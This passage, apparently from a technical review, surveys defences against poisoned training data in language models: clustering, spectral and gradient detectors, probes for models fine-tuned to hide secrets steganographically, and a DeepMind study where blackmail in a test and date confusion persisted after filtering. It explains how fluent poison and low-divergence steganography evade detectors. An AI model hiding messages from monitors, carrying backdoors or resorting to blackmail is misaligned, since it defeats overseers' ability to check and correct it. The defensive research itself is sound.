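Δ² ≥ 6σ² / ε

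where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. With 10% poison, a gap of 7.7σ is enough. With 0.5%, the guarantee requires about 35σ. The method can succeed with smaller gaps, but the proof gives no assurance that it will.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on images, with 5,000 clean examples per label and as few as 250 poisoned ones. It often removed all the poisoned images, and retraining reduced the attack's success rate to within 1% of a clean model's. But a defender who expected 250 poisoned images would remove 375 from each of the ten labels, so at least 3,500 of the 3,750 deleted images would be clean.

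### When poison does not form a group

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both assume that poisoned examples form a distinct group in the model's representations, a property Khaddaj and colleagues call latent separability. An attacker who knows about the defence can violate this assumption. An attacker using fluent poison may also violate it without trying to, since the model may be less likely to represent poisoned examples separately when they involve an ordinary topic or opinion. Embedding-based filters performed poorly on the data from Draganov and colleagues, which is consistent with this explanation.

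*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested both methods on poison without an explicit trigger. Each example paired a description of a programming task with code to perform it. The poisoned examples had ordinary descriptions and working code with a security flaw. The table compares spectral signatures, calculated with three models, with Semgrep, a program that searches code for known unsafe patterns. Each entry gives the precision, then the hit rate.

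| Detector | 5% poison | 20% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, CodeT5+ | 14% / 28% | 50% / 25% |
| Spectral signatures, AST-T5 | 7% / 8% | 25% / 12% |
| Spectral signatures, CodeBERT | 5% / 10% | 3% / 2% |
| Semgrep | 30% / 58% | 80% / 62% |

Random flagging would have a precision of 5% in the first column and 20% in the second. With CodeBERT and 20% poison, the detector's precision was far below 20%, so the poisoned examples must have been closer to the average than the clean ones.

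The best F1 was 0.34 for spectral signatures and 0.40 for activation clustering, both with 20% poison. A defender who flagged every example would have scored 0.33. Activation clustering was also unstable on clean data, where its false-alarm rate ranged from 1% to 61% depending on the model and clustering method. Semgrep did better because it looked for the harm itself, though it missed about 40% of the poison. Its advantage depends on the defender knowing what kind of harm to look for, and there is no comparable list of unsafe patterns for prose.

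Improta's results are direct evidence on fluent poison, but they come from tests on program code, with about 1,200 training examples and small models that are now several generations old. Newer models might represent the difference between safe and unsafe code more clearly. But the methods are not always more reliable on newer data. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering* reports a failure even on images with an explicit trigger, which are supposed to suit these methods.

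That test, from *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), used data that was 10% poisoned. Clustering caught none of the poisoned examples, and the spectral scores had an AUC of 0.545, barely better than chance. The paper doesn't explain why the spectral scores failed.

### Deviations across layers and gradients

A detector can also compare several layers of a model instead of relying on one. Hu, Ding and colleagues, in *DUP*, use a sample of clean texts to choose the three layers that best separate the ordinary labels. They then measure how far a new text lies from the clean average in each of those layers:

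distance = √[(f − c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − c)]

Here f is the text's representation, c is the clean average and Σ describes how the features of clean texts vary together. This Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where clean texts vary little. A separate score tracks how the representation changes from each layer to the next, and is high if most of the change follows a single direction. The detector puts both scores on the same scale, takes a weighted average and sets a threshold that should flag 5% of clean texts.

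Across three datasets, four models and four kinds of trigger, the average AUC was 0.98. The detector missed 6.3% of poisoned texts and flagged 5.9% of clean ones. It did worse on fluent triggers in film reviews. With BERT, it missed 32% of the texts with a style trigger and 44% of those with an unusual sentence structure. Most of the detector's performance came from the distance. Adding the layer-to-layer score raised the AUC from 0.86 to 0.99 in one of twelve comparisons, but changed it by at most 0.012 in the others.

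Hu and colleagues designed the detector to check inputs to a trained classifier, not to screen training data. A defender could apply it to training data after training a model on the suspect set, but would also need trusted clean examples. The models in their tests were trained on data that was 20% poisoned, so the results may not hold for backdoors trained with much less poison.

*GradSentry* screens suspect data without using clustering or training on the data. For each example, it calculates the gradient for the output layer, which describes how training on that example would change the layer's weights, and measures how evenly the gradient is spread over its 16 strongest directions. The reasoning is that a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, while a poisoned one must also teach it the link between trigger and response, which spreads the gradient more widely.

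The method caught all the poison in 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, including a style trigger. It took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example with a 7-billion-parameter model, so screening 10,000 examples would take three to eight minutes. But on one of the four datasets, more than 40% of the flagged examples were clean. All the attacks also used the same malicious output, an invitation to click on a link, so these results, like those for RFTC, give little evidence about poison whose responses are varied and ordinary.

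### Probes on fine-tuned models

After training, a defender can examine a model's outputs and activations for signs of tampering. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, did this for models fine-tuned to hide secrets in their outputs. Each model received a prompt containing a four-letter secret and wrote a fluent 32-token text in which each token carried one bit of the secret. Detecting steganography by the model itself is a different problem from screening a dataset.

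They argue that ordinary steganalysis is poorly suited to this problem because it compares a model's outputs with normal ones, and any fine-tuning changes the outputs. A model fine-tuned on legal documents will differ from the original in perplexity and KL divergence whether or not it hides anything. In their experiments, the models that hid secrets mostly stayed within the range that heavy fine-tuning can produce.

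They also calculate how little a model's word probabilities would have to change. In one example, hiding ten bits per token requires a KL divergence of only about 0.04 bits per token. This assumes that the token needed for the message is always the model's second choice. But hiding ten bits means dividing the vocabulary into 1,024 groups, and the best token in the required group would usually rank much lower, so the actual change would be larger. The general argument about fine-tuning doesn't depend on this figure.

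Westphal and colleagues therefore examined the models' activations with linear probes, which predict a piece of information from the activations of a given layer. They recorded activations while each model wrote 1,000 texts in response to unfamiliar kinds of prompts. Probes on later layers recovered the secrets with up to 33% higher accuracy in the fine-tuned models than in the base models. At the final layer, probes for individual bits generally reached 95% to 100% accuracy, compared with about 60% in the base models. These probes required knowledge of how the model encoded the secret. Another kind, designed to recover a representation of the secret without that knowledge, also did better on the fine-tuned models, but by a smaller margin.

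The signal did not depend on whether anyone could decode the text. In a control experiment, the models scrambled the secret so that nobody could recover it from the output alone. In six of eight cases, the probes that did not need the code still found a stronger trace than they did in the base model. The two exceptions were versions of Ministral-8B with all their weights fine-tuned.

Probes can evidently recognise the effects of almost any fine-tuning, so a difference between a fine-tuned model and its base is not suspicious in itself. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a probe meant to distinguish honest from dishonest models had an AUC of about 0.99 to 1.00, but so did a probe that distinguished two models fine-tuned on data unrelated to honesty. Westphal and colleagues used their probes to recover a particular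 secret, which is a more specific test, but a model fine-tuned on harmless responses to the same prompts would have been a better control than the base model.

Probes are also harder to use for screening data because a defender usually knows neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour, whereas Westphal and colleagues knew which secrets to look for. A probe might help to confirm a specific suspicion, such as that the model reacts unusually to one person's name, but the defender would need access to the model's activations and a comparison model trained on clean data.

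### Changing who wrote the responses

Even when a defender can identify suspicious examples, deleting them may not remove the behaviour. The clearest evidence comes from Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (June 2026). The researchers investigated why Gemini models had certain unwanted traits after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on unpoisoned data, and why filtering that data often failed to remove those traits.

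They studied three traits: doubting that the year was 2026 (date confusion), resorting to blackmail in a highly artificial test, and showing negative emotion after a user repeatedly told the model that it was wrong.

The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the data for Olmo 3, an open model. They kept the prompts the same but varied which model had written the responses. Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not with the original responses, by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, or with new ones from Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1.

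They then selected the 734 prompts for which either Gemini's response or the original one mentioned a date, and treated these separately from the other 9,266:

| Responses to the 734 date prompts | Responses to the other prompts | Date confusion after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Original | Yes |
| Original | Gemini | No |
| None, prompts dropped | Gemini | Yes, almost unchanged |

Blackmail followed the same pattern, with 540 prompts that had led to role-play. In both cases, using a different model to write a small share of the responses removed the trait, while deleting those examples had almost no effect.

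One possible reason is that the remaining Gemini responses contained milder forms of the behaviour that the filter did not recognise. Another is that the model learned a general character from those responses, including the unwanted trait. Google DeepMind could not tell which explanation was right. Subliminal learning seems less likely, because the teacher and student started from different initial weights.

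Replacing a response is also a stronger intervention than deleting it, because it not only removes an example of date confusion but also adds an example of a model handling the date normally. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the 734 Gemini responses were the only source of the trait, and the result of deleting them suggests they were not.

Negative emotion depended little on which model had written the responses, but it fell when the researchers changed the prompts. Blackmail rose again when they used Gemini's responses for just 89 prompts, less than 1% of the data.

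### Recording where data came from

The DeepMind study is only indirect evidence about poisoning, since the traits arose by accident and ran through much of one model's output. A single attacker's poison may be confined to the examples the attacker touched, and deleting all of those would then work. But if an attacker has compromised the model that writes the responses, the case is much closer to the one in the study. Suppose this model wrote 2,000 of a dataset's 10,000 responses and a screen flags 30 of them. Deleting those 30 leaves 1,970 responses from the compromised model. If the owner knows which responses it wrote, another model can rewrite all 2,000.

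This requires a record of each example's provenance, meaning where it came from and what has happened to it since. For a model-written response, the record should include the model's name and version, its instructions and settings, and any later edits. It should also identify who supplied the example, because a trustworthy model's response can pass through a dishonest contributor. These details are easy to record while someone is assembling the dataset but may be impossible to reconstruct afterwards. They also let the owner run the two-sample tests on contributors and on each model that wrote responses.

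Writing new responses from the prompts alone should remove a payload in the old responses if the model that writes them is clean. Any triggers in the prompts would then be paired with normal answers. This is an inference; the back-translation trial instead changed the prompts and left the malicious responses in place. The method requires a new response for every affected prompt and may discard good human writing. The replacement model can also introduce new faults. In the DeepMind experiments, student models generally showed more date confusion or blackmail if their teacher models did.

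Knowing where each example came from does not by itself show which source is bad. Baracaldo and colleagues proposed a provenance-based defence in 2017, but Chen, Carvalho and colleagues say it needs too much retraining to be practical for neural networks. They also object that the defence judges data by how it affects a model's performance, which reveals a backdoor only if the test examples contain the trigger.

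Records can also be wrong. A contributor may pass off a model's work as their own or name the wrong model, and someone may alter a file after a trusted source publishes it. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, can reveal later changes if the owner got the original hash through a secure route. It can't reveal poison that was already in the file when the hash was calculated.
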